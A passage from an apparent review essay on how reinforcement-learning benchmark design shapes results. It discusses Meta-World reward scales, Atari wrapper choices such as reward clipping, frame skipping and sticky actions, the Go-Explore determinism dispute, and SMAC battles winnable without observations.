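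This would give PCGrad an advantage on V1, and it had one on ten tasks, where it scored 70.5, about level with Soft Modularization and well ahead of MOORE and PaCo. McLean and colleagues suggest that both leading methods do well because they reduce conflict between tasks, PCGrad by editing gradients and Soft Modularization by giving tasks partly separate routes through the network. This explanation fits the 50-task results less well. PCGrad scored 45.8 on them, far below MOORE's 61.2, although the text of *Meta-World+* ranks PCGrad above MOORE. Both of PCGrad's scores are also far below the 90 and 70 in its original paper. McLean and colleagues could not reproduce those results and suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

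McLean and colleagues also tracked the critic's error in a simpler multi-task version of SAC. The error was much lower on V2, and the success rate was higher. They take this as evidence that the critic models returns better when tasks share a scale. The lower error is weak evidence, because squared errors shrink with the rewards even if the critic is no more accurate. V1 also differs from V2 in more than scale, since it rewards a set sequence of movements and sometimes doesn't lead to success. Dividing each task's V1 reward by its own constant, so that all tasks had the same range, would show how much of the difference comes from scale alone.

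Other experiments do suggest that the critic is the weak spot. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) enlarged a simple multi-task baseline until it had as many weights as the specialised designs. It then outperformed them, and enlarging the critic helped more than enlarging the policy. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the 50 tasks in another simulator, with a different arm and retuned rewards, and found that gradient conflicts arose mostly in the critic.

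The benchmark by Joshi and colleagues also reversed an older ranking. Yu and colleagues had found success rates of 68% for multi-task SAC and 31% for multi-task PPO on ten tasks. Joshi and colleagues ran many simulations in parallel to collect experience quickly, and found that PPO did much better than SAC. The arm, the rewards and the amount of experience all differed between the two studies, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

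### Methods that learn to adapt

Researchers also use Meta-World to test meta-learning methods, which train on some tasks to learn new ones quickly. The methods train on 10 or 45 tasks and are then tested on five new ones. McLean and colleagues tested two such methods. MAML looks for starting weights that let the policy learn a new task with a little further training. RL² gives the policy a running record of its observations, actions and rewards, and the policy learns to use it to adapt.

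MAML did about equally well under the V1 and V2 reward functions. RL² matched it under V2 but did much worse under V1, so a researcher using only V1 would conclude that MAML is the better method.

McLean and colleagues attribute this to how each method uses rewards. Both train with policy gradients, which depend on how much better the results were than a baseline prediction. In this experiment the baseline was a simple linear formula refitted to each batch of experience, so it could match large returns immediately, whereas a neural critic would need many small updates. The policy's training signal therefore stayed moderate in size on both versions. But RL² also feeds the raw rewards into the policy as an input, so on V1 the policy can receive a number like 1,200 alongside coordinates and gripper readings. This explanation is plausible but untested, and rescaling the reward input would be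 a simple way to check it.

### What a version number settles

McLean and colleagues' release of Meta-World offers both the V1 and V2 rewards, without adding a third set, and they ask researchers to state which they used. Some later work uses this release, including *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a model to predict dense rewards using 24 of its environments. The choice of reward function therefore determines what that model learns to predict. Other work still uses the older tasks, such as *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025), which reports results on the v1 version of the ten-task set.

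Task names in the new release end in "v3", which can mislead because there is no V3 reward. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes its tasks as the official v3 environments, but that label alone does not identify the reward function.

The reward version also doesn't determine the length of an episode. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* uses 150 steps, and *To Retain or to Adapt?* allows up to 500. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) tested the hand-written policies that come with Meta-World, which involve no learning. With 150 steps, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on only 42 of the 50 tasks, and only 50% of the time on the disassembly task. With 200 steps, they exceeded 90% on all 50. A learned policy could therefore score lower under the shorter limit simply because it ran out of time.

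Even complete documentation would not settle which reward function is the better test. Rewards for real tasks do not come on a common scale, so V1 is useful for testing whether a method can cope with the mismatch. But researchers can already correct for it directly with methods such as PopArt, which normalises the critic's output. A high score on V1 may therefore reflect how a method handles large numbers more than how well it shares skills between tasks. V2 is closer to a test of sharing, provided that someone has first balanced the rewards by hand. McLean and colleagues suggest that researchers could use both. In their results, Soft Modularization beats PaCo on both versions and both task sets, which is stronger evidence than a lead on one, though the doubt about PaCo's safeguards remains.

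The answer may also depend on the critic. Some critics divide the range of possible returns into bins and predict a probability for each one. A large return changes which bin is correct without producing a proportionally larger error. Unequal scales should therefore affect such a critic less than SAC's usual one.

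## Atari: games made for players, adapted by researchers

Atari games are the best-known repurposed environments, which researchers adopt after someone else has made them for another use. Commercial programmers wrote the games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, decades before PPO or DQN existed. The programmers therefore couldn't have adjusted a game until one of these algorithms learned it, as Meta-World's designers could with PPO.

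### The argument for independence

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced software that lets a learning program play dozens of these games. They argued that the games make a better test than problems that researchers write:

1. The aim is general competence, meaning an algorithm that copes with many tasks without anyone tailoring it to each one.
2. A handful of research problems cannot measure this. Researchers can fit an algorithm to them, and the results leave out the expert work it would take to move the algorithm to a new problem.
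3. A fair test needs problems that are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might meet in practice, and free of experimenter's bias because an independent party created them.
4. Atari games meet these conditions. Programmers made more than 500 of them, from shooters and sports to puzzles and adventures, and designed them to challenge human players.

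The alternative at the time was the research competition, where researchers supplied most of the problems. Bellemare and colleagues thought these problems reflected what the field was already working on. Mountain Car, for example, appeared repeatedly. They also compared Atari's Pong with versions of Pong that researchers had written. The research versions lasted 200 to 1,000 steps, and some gave the agent only five or six numbers to observe. The Atari game can last 10,000 steps, the agent sees the whole screen, and predicting the paddle's position requires knowing the last 18 actions. A researcher designing a clean test would probably not have made the paddle's position depend on so many past actions.

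The games' independent origin is a strong defence against deliberate tailoring, since a programmer in 1980 could not have set out to favour DQN. But a game can still suit a method by accident, and the defence covers only the original games, not researchers' changes to them. The condition that the games be interesting is weaker because it relies on what people find challenging to indicate what an agent might face in practice, and a game can be challenging without resembling anything outside video games.

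### From cartridge to research environment

Researchers turn an Atari game into a research environment with software called a wrapper. The wrapper supplies a reward function and a rule about how often the player must act, neither of which is in the game cartridge. The basic wrapper is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs each game in an emulator, shows the agent the screen and passes the agent's joystick moves to the game. The code for DQN and its successors added further rules.

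ALE's reward is the change in the game's score since the previous step. This is a natural choice, though Bellemare and colleagues note that people often play without trying to maximise their score. The reward suits methods that explore by acting at random in games that award points often. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very sparse rewards, such methods have almost nothing to learn from. Games that subtract points cause a different problem, because an agent can avoid losing points by not playing. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a policy that did nothing beat every learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tried. An agent in Tennis can put off serving forever, so ALE also offers a time limit.

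### Clipped rewards

Some games award single points and others thousands. DQN's designers wanted to use the same learning settings for every game, so they changed all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1, leaving rewards of 0 unchanged. Without this clipping, larger rewards would produce larger weight updates, as they did for the shared critics in Meta-World.

Clipping also removes the difference between large and small rewards. If an agent has time to shoot either five small ships worth 20 points each or one mothership worth 1,000, clipping every positive reward to 1 makes the small ships worth 5 in total and the mothership worth 1, so the agent is trained to choose the option that scores fewer points in the game.

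| | Five small ships | One mothership |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clipped reward | 5 | 1 |

A method that trains on clipped rewards will learn to shoot the small ships and score a tenth of what it could have. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that researchers train many agents on clipped rewards but evaluate them on the game's own score.

Clipping therefore helps methods that handle large numbers poorly, but removes information that other methods could use. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested this with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games. Without clipping, the typical size of a weight update varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this factor to almost 10,000, and PopArt, an automatic rescaling method, reduced it to less than 100. PopArt also let the agent learn from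 the full rewards. In Time Pilot, the agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and opened the next level.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained agents to each play all 57 games, with and without clipping. The scores are medians across games, as a percentage of a human tester's score.

| | Clipped rewards | Full rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Barely 60% | Near 0% |
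| Agent with PopArt | 110% | 101% |

PopArt outperformed the ordinary agent by about 100 points without reward clipping and by about 50 points with it. A researcher who used only clipped rewards would underestimate how much the ordinary agent depends on clipping.

Reward clipping works as well as it does on Atari partly because of how the games are designed. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit many of them. It would be a poor strategy in a game where the score depended on a few large rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists several later agents, including Agent57, that train on unclipped rewards and compress the return estimates instead.

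### Lives, frames and buttons

In many Atari games the player has several lives. ALE originally ended an episode only when the game was over, but DQN's code ended each training episode at the first lost life, while still testing the agent on whole games. This helps methods that learn from estimates of future return. For example, an agent that earns 0.1 points per step on average, with a discount factor of 0.99, has an expected return of about 10. If losing a life only means waiting 20 steps, the expected return drops to about 8, which gives the agent little reason to be careful, but if it ends the episode, the return drops to zero. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ignoring lives, because the signal is specific to certain games and can make an agent play worse.

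The console draws 60 frames per second, but most research code lets the agent act only on every fourth or fifth frame and repeats its last action in between. This frame skipping helps methods that explore at random, because holding an action for several frames moves the player further than choosing a new random action on every frame. It also means that the same discount factor covers more of the game, because the discount applies per decision. One hundred decisions cover 1.7 seconds of play if the agent acts on every frame, 6.7 seconds if it acts on every fourth, and five minutes if it acts on every 180th.

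*Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which a skip of 180 frames gave the best results on Seaquest, a submarine game. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) explain that a longer skip leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, which can help learning more than the loss of control hurts it. The best skip depends on the game. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) found similar scores on Seaquest with skips of 8 and 30 (2,064 and 2,093 for one network), but reports that a skip of 30 is disastrous in Breakout, where the player has to meet a moving ball. A very low skip lets the agent react faster than any person can. A fixed skip of four removes some of the benefit of methods that learn how long to hold each action.

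ALE can also restrict which inputs the agent can use. The console accepts 18, but only four matter in Breakout, and by default ALE gives the agent only those four. A value-based method then doesn't have to learn that the other 14 add nothing.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured the combined effect of several of these choices on scores. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's published median was 4.20%. When they trained it without the life signal, with all 18 inputs and with occasional random repeats of the previous input (sticky actions), the median was 2.61%. The drop of 1.6 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. The figure is rough because they used their own version of Rainbow and a single seed for most games. They also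 changed all three rules at once, so the result does not show which rule mattered most.

Time limits also distort scores. Some papers stop a game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is about six times as high under the longer limit. Toromanoff and colleagues add that the best methods often reach the highest score possible in 30 minutes, in which case small differences between their scores mean nothing.

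### A joystick for other methods

The number of possible actions comes partly from the console. The Atari joystick moves smoothly, but it can signal only nine positions, and a button doubles these to 18. In *CALE*, Farebrother and Castro (2024) argue that this action set had a profound effect on research. Researchers concentrated on Atari when testing methods based on Q-learning, the value-based family that includes DQN. They tested policy-gradient methods and actor-critic methods such as SAC mostly on simulated robots. Farebrother and Castro do not count papers to support this, and they acknowledge that some methods in the second group have discrete versions that researchers test on Atari. If they are right, researchers spent years improving each family on tasks where the other was seldom tested.

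Farebrother and Castro's Continuous Arcade Learning Environment keeps the games and changes only the controls. The agent produces three numbers that set how far to push the stick, in which direction, and whether to press the button. A threshold then converts the stick's position into one of the joystick's nine signals. Farebrother and Castro used a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, diagonal signals would be impossible, because a stick pushed fully into a corner reaches only about 0.71 along each axis.

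They trained SAC with these controls for 200 million frames on each of 60 games and compared it with DQN on the ordinary controls. Overall, SAC scored about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a human tester's score, far below DQN. Among the ten games they plot separately, SAC was ahead in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, about level in four, and behind in Bank Heist, Breakout and Space Invaders.

Farebrother and Castro think tuning is the most likely reason for the overall gap. Earlier researchers had tuned DQN specifically for these games, and nobody had tuned SAC for the new controls. SAC also lacked the reduced button sets, and its starting settings made it push the stick to the right. The smooth controls alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because a version of SAC that chose among discrete actions did even worse. Finding out which method suits the games better would require a similar tuning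 effort for SAC.

### Which games count, and how

With dozens of games, researchers have to decide which to include and how to combine the scores. Bellemare and colleagues faced this problem in their first experiments, which gave one learning algorithm five different descriptions of the game. A description called LSH had by far the highest average score, but only because of its result on Zaxxon, a shooting game where it scored 3,365 and the next-best description scored 2,069. Another description, BASS, scored higher than LSH on 36 games and lower on 17.

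The median is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme result. Many recent papers use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, uses it instead of an ordinary mean because a few very high scores can inflate the latter. But the interquartile mean can also leave out a method's failures on the hardest games, since these may fall in the lowest quarter.

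In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked seven offline methods on each of 46 Atari games and compared each ranking with the ranking by median score across all the games. The average rank correlation was about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This means that the ranking on a typical game reversed about five of the 21 pairs of methods. The ranking by mean score also differed from the ranking by median. Dehghani and colleagues chose offline methods because their results vary less from run to run, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the disagreement. A varied set of games should also produce some disagreement. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of several agents on 57 games with a consensus ranking and found less disagreement, with 15 games differing significantly from the consensus.

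A researcher who can run only a few games has a lot of freedom in choosing them. The first DQN paper used seven. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) used published scores for 62 algorithms to test how well such subsets predict an algorithm's median score over all 57 games.

| Games used | Typical error in predicted median |
|---|---|
| DQN's seven games | 39% |
| Name This Game alone | 27% |
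| Atari-5 (Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix, Q*bert) | 10% |

Scores on one well-chosen game predicted an algorithm's median score across the full Atari benchmark better than scores on the seven games first used to test DQN. Scores on Pong, Tennis and Surround had almost no predictive value, probably because these games have low maximum scores that most algorithms reach. The games where rewards are hardest to find were also poor predictors, because many algorithms do no better on them than random play.

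Even Atari-5 can reverse a close result. Rainbow's true median is 227% of the human score and IQN's is 237%, but Atari-5 predicts 225% for Rainbow and 215% for IQN. Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no subset can preserve every ordering, since two algorithms may differ only on a game that it leaves out. More fundamentally, Atari-5 predicts the usual median from how past algorithms performed, so its predictions could be wrong for a new kind of method with different strengths. It also cannot show whether the median is a good summary.

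Game selection matters most for methods that specialize in a particular kind of game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that curiosity-driven methods help on Montezuma's Revenge, the game their designers often used to develop them, but typically reduce scores on easier games.

### Tuning on the test

Bellemare and colleagues guarded against fitting methods to particular games by tuning their algorithms on five (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and testing them on 50 others. They drew the 50 at random from 123 suitable games with their own Wikipedia pages. DISCO, a way of describing the screen that tries to detect objects, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest.

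Later researchers often dropped the split. Machado and colleagues found papers in which researchers had chosen their settings using all the games, and some in which they had chosen different settings for each game. The games' programmers knew nothing about the methods, but much of the benefit of that independence is lost when the methods' designers know the games so well.

### The effective horizon

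The experiments so far show that rankings differ between games without saying what it is about a game that makes a method succeed. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a property that can be calculated from a game's rules and rewards. They define it through a very simple algorithm called GORP, which works out what to do one step at a time. At each step, GORP

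- tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions,
- follows each sequence with random play to the end of the episode, $m$ times over,
- and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

The effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In an episode of $T$ steps, GORP then needs $T^2 A^H$ steps of experience.

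If a game has 3 actions and 50 steps, and looking one action ahead with 9 random continuations per action is enough, the effective horizon is $1 + \log_3 9 = 3$. GORP then needs $50^2 \times 3^3 = 67{,}500$ steps, while searching through whole sequences of actions could take about $10^{25}$. The effective horizon is short when a good first move pays off on average even if the agent plays at random afterwards, but it is about as long as the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at 10.2 or less for the first 50 steps of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. PPO and DQN both solve this part of the game in under 1.5 million steps.

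They tested the idea on 155 environments, 67 of them from Atari games, after mapping every state that an agent could reach. In 104 of the 155, an agent could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest expected reward if it played at random from then on. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104 environments and in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon also predicted how much experience each method would need. The rank correlation between predicted and actual amounts was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for a worst-case formula based on the number of actions and steps. The effective horizon correctly predicted whether a method would succeed within five million steps 86% of the time. Always guessing success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, two older measures reached 85%, so the improvement over them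 was negligible.

These results slightly weaken the case for independence. PPO and DQN both explore mostly at random, and they do well in games where random play is enough to show which moves are good. A game that awards points for every small success, perhaps to keep players interested, will tend to have a short effective horizon. A benchmark full of such games would favour PPO and DQN over methods that explore more deliberately, even if nobody designed it to.

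Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the effective horizon only for shortened games of at most 200 steps, in which the same actions always have the same result. They also ran GORP itself on seven full-length games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of them on three more, which suggests that the idea also holds for longer games. But GORP produces a fixed list of actions, so it would fail in a game with any real randomness. The measure also does not account for a network's ability to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

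### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Castro writes that researchers increasingly consider ALE saturated, but argues that it remains useful for understanding how methods learn. Newer work uses the same games but continues to change the experimental setup. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports results on ten games from a "challenging" set, with episodes of up to 30 minutes. It gives the mean, median and interquartile mean, so readers can check whether the choice of average affects the results, though the choice of games still might. It uses five runs per game for most methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs on a 26-game benchmark with much less training.

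*AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 fast-paced games to test vision-language models, which take in images and text. The benchmark pauses the game while the model works out its next actions. In Assault, an enemy shot can reach the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, so a slow model could not react in time without the pause. Each test lasts 30 seconds, and if the player loses early, the game restarts at once. These rules favour models that reason slowly and collect points quickly, and they attach little penalty to losing.

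*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The game still runs in ALE, on a small computer instead of an original console, but it no longer pauses for the agent. The screen, camera and motors together take about 165 milliseconds to respond, not counting any time a neural network needs to choose an action. That delay leaves very little time to dodge the shot in Assault. The setup keeps other parts of the wrapper. The robot chooses among the same 18 actions, and the screen displays each reward to the camera as −1, 0 or 1.

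Their agent, a relative of DQN, learned to play all six games they tried, Assault among them, in sessions of about five and a half hours. Javed and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a second robot of the same design, where the policies did worse on every game. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. They let the agent keep learning on the second robot in two games, and its play improved. They tested only one learning algorithm, so it is not known whether methods would rank differently when the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. But a policy that depends on exact timing can look flawless in an emulator, where every button press takes effect on schedule.

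## Predictable environments and methods that memorise actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and ALE starts each game from the same state every time. In almost all the games, the same list of joystick moves therefore always has the same result. A method can do well in such a deterministic environment by finding one high-scoring list of moves, storing it and repeating it. This list is an open-loop policy because it ignores what the agent observes, whereas a closed-loop policy uses the observations to choose each action.

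In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an open-loop policy, which picks each action from the step number alone, can match any other policy. Suppose an expert plays one game of Space Invaders in the emulator and someone records every move. Replaying those moves gives the same score, because the aliens will be in the same places at the same moments. But if one alien fires slightly later than before, the recorded moves may be useless from then on, while the expert would see the shot and dodge it.

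### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, a method that some of them designed to exploit this property. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened in its games so far. The root is the start of the game, and each node is a history, the full record of actions and screens up to that point. Two identical screens reached by different moves are separate nodes, so the Brute never applies what it learned in one situation to a similar one. Each episode has three stages:

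1. From the root, the Brute follows the actions with the highest estimated values, and occasionally takes a random one instead.
2. When it tries an action at a node for the first time, it records the screen and the reward that followed. One sample per action is enough, because the result will never change.
3. When the game ends, it works backwards along the path it took and updates the value of each action.

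The update is

$$\hat{q}(h, a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h', b)$$

where $h$ is the history before action $a$, $r$ is the reward, and $h'$ is the history afterwards. An action that the Brute has never tried counts as minus infinity. The value of an action is therefore the best result the Brute has actually achieved after taking it. If its best game scored 300 and a random move at step 900 leads to a game that scores 340, the values along the first 900 steps change to reflect the better ending, and the next episode follows the new path. Random moves become rarer at nodes the Brute has visited often, so it mostly keeps the opening of its best game and experiments with the rest.

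An earlier paper, which used a different evaluation protocol, reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had set aside for tuning. They ran each method for 50 million frames and averaged its scores over the last 100 training episodes. The Brute beat DQN on only two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders. In Freeway it scored 1.1, while DQN scored 32.2. Memorising was not always the best approach even when nothing in the game was random, but a method that could not generalise could still lead on some games.

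### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy, called sticky actions, makes the joystick slightly unreliable. If the agent chooses action $a$ at frame $t$, the emulator carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action from the previous frame. They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. When the agent changes its action, the change takes effect at once 75% of the time, and otherwise the emulator draws again on the next frame. The chance of a delay of exactly $k$ frames is $0.25^k \times 0.75$ (the formula printed in the paper has the two probabilities the wrong way round). The average delay is a third of a frame, or about one 180th of a second.

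A player who watches the screen would hardly notice these delays. But if a stored list changes action 100 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The Brute can learn under sticky actions by estimating how often each outcome follows each action, but small delays keep producing new histories, so it rarely returns to a node deep in its tree.

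| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The ranking reversed on Asterix and Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, which lost about 90% or more of its score on both games. Their conclusion slightly understates the effect on their third method, a simpler value-based learner with hand-designed descriptions of the screen, which lost nearly a fifth of its score on the same two games.

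Researchers had tried other kinds of randomness. In DQN's evaluation, the agent did nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each test game. This defeats a single stored list of actions, but the rest of the game stays deterministic, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds uncertainty throughout, but it can ruin good play in a game like Q*bert, where one wrong hop sends the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can probably avoid such a fall by letting go of the joystick before landing.

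Randomness can also reveal differences between methods that do not memorise moves. BYOL-Explore is a curiosity-driven method that rewards the agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) introduced a variant, BYOL-Hindsight, that tries to discount surprises due to chance, and compared the two on Montezuma's Revenge, with three seeds, by counting the rooms each agent discovered. Without sticky actions, they did equally well. With sticky actions and no reward except curiosity, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. BYOL-Explore probably stalled because it could keep earning reward, without going anywhere, by failing to predict whether an action would stick.

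### The dispute over Go-Explore

The best-known argument about determinism also concerned Montezuma's Revenge. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) reported average scores of 35,410 for one version of the method and 469,209 for another. The best earlier method that learned without human demonstrations had averaged 11,347.

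Go-Explore has two phases. The first builds an archive of places in the game, called cells, with the best path found so far to each. In the basic version, a cell is the screen shrunk to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels, so that similar situations count as one. The higher-scoring version defines a cell by facts such as the player's position, the room, the level and the keys held. The method repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, and explores from there with random actions. It adds new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored path when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.

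Go-Explore's method of returning to earlier cells was controversial. The algorithm saved the emulator's complete state at each cell and loaded it again later, as a player reloads a saved game. It could also have replayed the stored actions, which works in a deterministic game, but loading let it complete the first level 45 times faster. This phase used no neural network.

The result is a list of moves as fragile as the Brute's. The second phase uses this list as a demonstration to train a neural network. PPO trains the network from a point near the end of the demonstration until it scores at least as well as the demonstration did from there. The starting point then moves gradually earlier until the network can play from the beginning. Because this phase includes randomness, the network has to learn to react to the screen. In the first experiments, the only randomness was the random wait at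 the start.

Critics objected that the rival methods had solved a harder problem. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for instance, added a curiosity-style reward to PPO and trained it throughout with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. It reported an average score of 11,618 over three runs. Its agent had to find its way through the game again in every episode under these conditions, while Go-Explore could load a saved state in front of the next unexplored door.

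In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, the games researcher Julian Togelius said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and searches instead. He thought it could suit a warehouse robot if the layout never changed. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI criticised simulated environments more broadly. In many of them, the world is deterministic and stands still while the agent computes its next action, and Mahmood said that these differences from the real world had made learning on physical robots difficult.

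Lehman and colleagues responded in December by testing the existing networks with sticky actions. They then added sticky actions to the second phase and trained again. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports further results with both sticky actions and random waits. The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

| Randomness in second phase | Randomness in test | Cells from screen image | Cells from game facts |
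|---|---|---|---|
| Random wait | Random wait | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Random wait | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| Both (2019 paper) | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The second row supports the critics. Sticky actions cut the first score by 45% and the second by 85%, so the original networks had relied heavily on the game being predictable. The last two rows support Go-Explore's designers, because the retrained networks scored far more than any rival even with sticky actions. The highest score in a single game in the 2019 paper was 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million.

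Ecoffet and colleagues defend the method by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, the finished policy must handle randomness, but training can take place without it. In the second, no simulator is available, so the method must learn amid randomness. They expect most applications of reinforcement learning to be of the first kind, since current methods need huge amounts of experience and can take dangerous actions while they learn. Almost any simulator can be made deterministic, and they see no principled reason not to do this when it solves a problem that nothing else has solved. They propose separate benchmarks for the two kinds.

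This is a good argument for an engineer who needs one controller that works, but a weaker defence of the original comparison, which ranked Go-Explore against methods built to handle randomness during training. The December update limits the claim to tests where only the final policy faces randomness, and acknowledges that random network distillation, a curiosity-driven method, still held the record where training must include randomness.

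The amount of experience also differed. In the basic version, each final network learned from ten demonstrations, each from an exploration run of 1.2 billion frames, and then trained for another 4.35 billion. That makes at least 16 billion frames, compared with 2 billion for the agent that scored 11,618. But more experience alone would not have closed the gap. Ecoffet and colleagues note that methods without an exploration bonus scored 2,500 or less even with up to 22 billion frames.

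The archive of cells contributed something that reloading emulator states alone did not. Standard planning algorithms can also save and reload states, but UCT, a leading one, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a case where their approach would fail. Suppose an agent can cross a busy highway on foot or take a longer route over a bridge. In a deterministic simulator, the cars pass at the same times in every run, so the first phase will find a gap and store the short route. No policy can follow that route safely once the traffic varies, and the archive may have discarded the bridge route because it was longer. They suggest keeping more alternative paths for the second phase, but they had not measured how common this problem is.

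A 2021 paper in *Nature* addressed the objection to reloading. According to Technology Networks' *Algorithm Racks Up Superhuman Scores in 55 Classic Atari Games*, the team showed that a trained agent could return to a chosen part of the game by playing, without the simulator placing it there. NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps* reports that Go-Explore beat the best earlier algorithms 85.5% of the time on 55 Atari games. The team had the budget to run the second phase on only 11 of them, so it did not test whether Go-Explore could turn the stored paths into a robust policy on the other 44.

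Having the agent return to an earlier state by playing makes the central idea, going back before exploring further, usable in environments whose state can't be saved and reloaded, but it doesn't make the 2018 comparison fair.

### StarCraft battles without observations

Determinism can also go unnoticed in a benchmark when no method is designed to exploit it. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. Each agent sees only what is near its soldier, so SMAC became a standard test of whether agents can cooperate with incomplete information. The game is a repurposed environment, but researchers set up the battles, and each one starts with the same units in the same positions every time.

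In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents in SMAC needed to see anything. They trained agents with two leading methods, MAPPO (a version of PPO for teams) and QMIX (a value-based method that combines the agents' separate estimates into one for the whole team). One set of agents received the usual observations. The other received only an identity number and the current time step, so each agent could learn only a schedule of actions. The training software could still use the full state of the battle, as is normal in SMAC, but the finished policies could not.

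Agents trained with MAPPO but without observations did as well as agents with observations on several of the easier battles, including one with two stalkers and three zealots on each side. When 27 marines faced 30, they won often, but clearly less often than agents with observations. Ellis and colleagues tried QMIX on the battles that MAPPO had not completely solved without observations, and it did well on some where MAPPO had learned nothing. Both methods failed on only four battles, including one in which six zealots have to block a corridor against 24 zerglings.

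A second experiment tested whether the team's return, as estimated by trained QMIX agents, could be predicted with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of an episode, the time step alone predicted it with an error of 5–10%. The estimates barely depended on events on the battlefield, because the same events happened at about the same times in every episode.

This undermines SMAC as a test of cooperation with incomplete information. If every battle unfolds the same way, an agent can learn to turn left at step 40 without a teammate telling it about an enemy beyond its view. A method still has to discover a winning schedule for a whole team, so the results do not show that SMAC is easy. They show that a schedule would often have been enough, not that the usual agents rely on one when they have observations.

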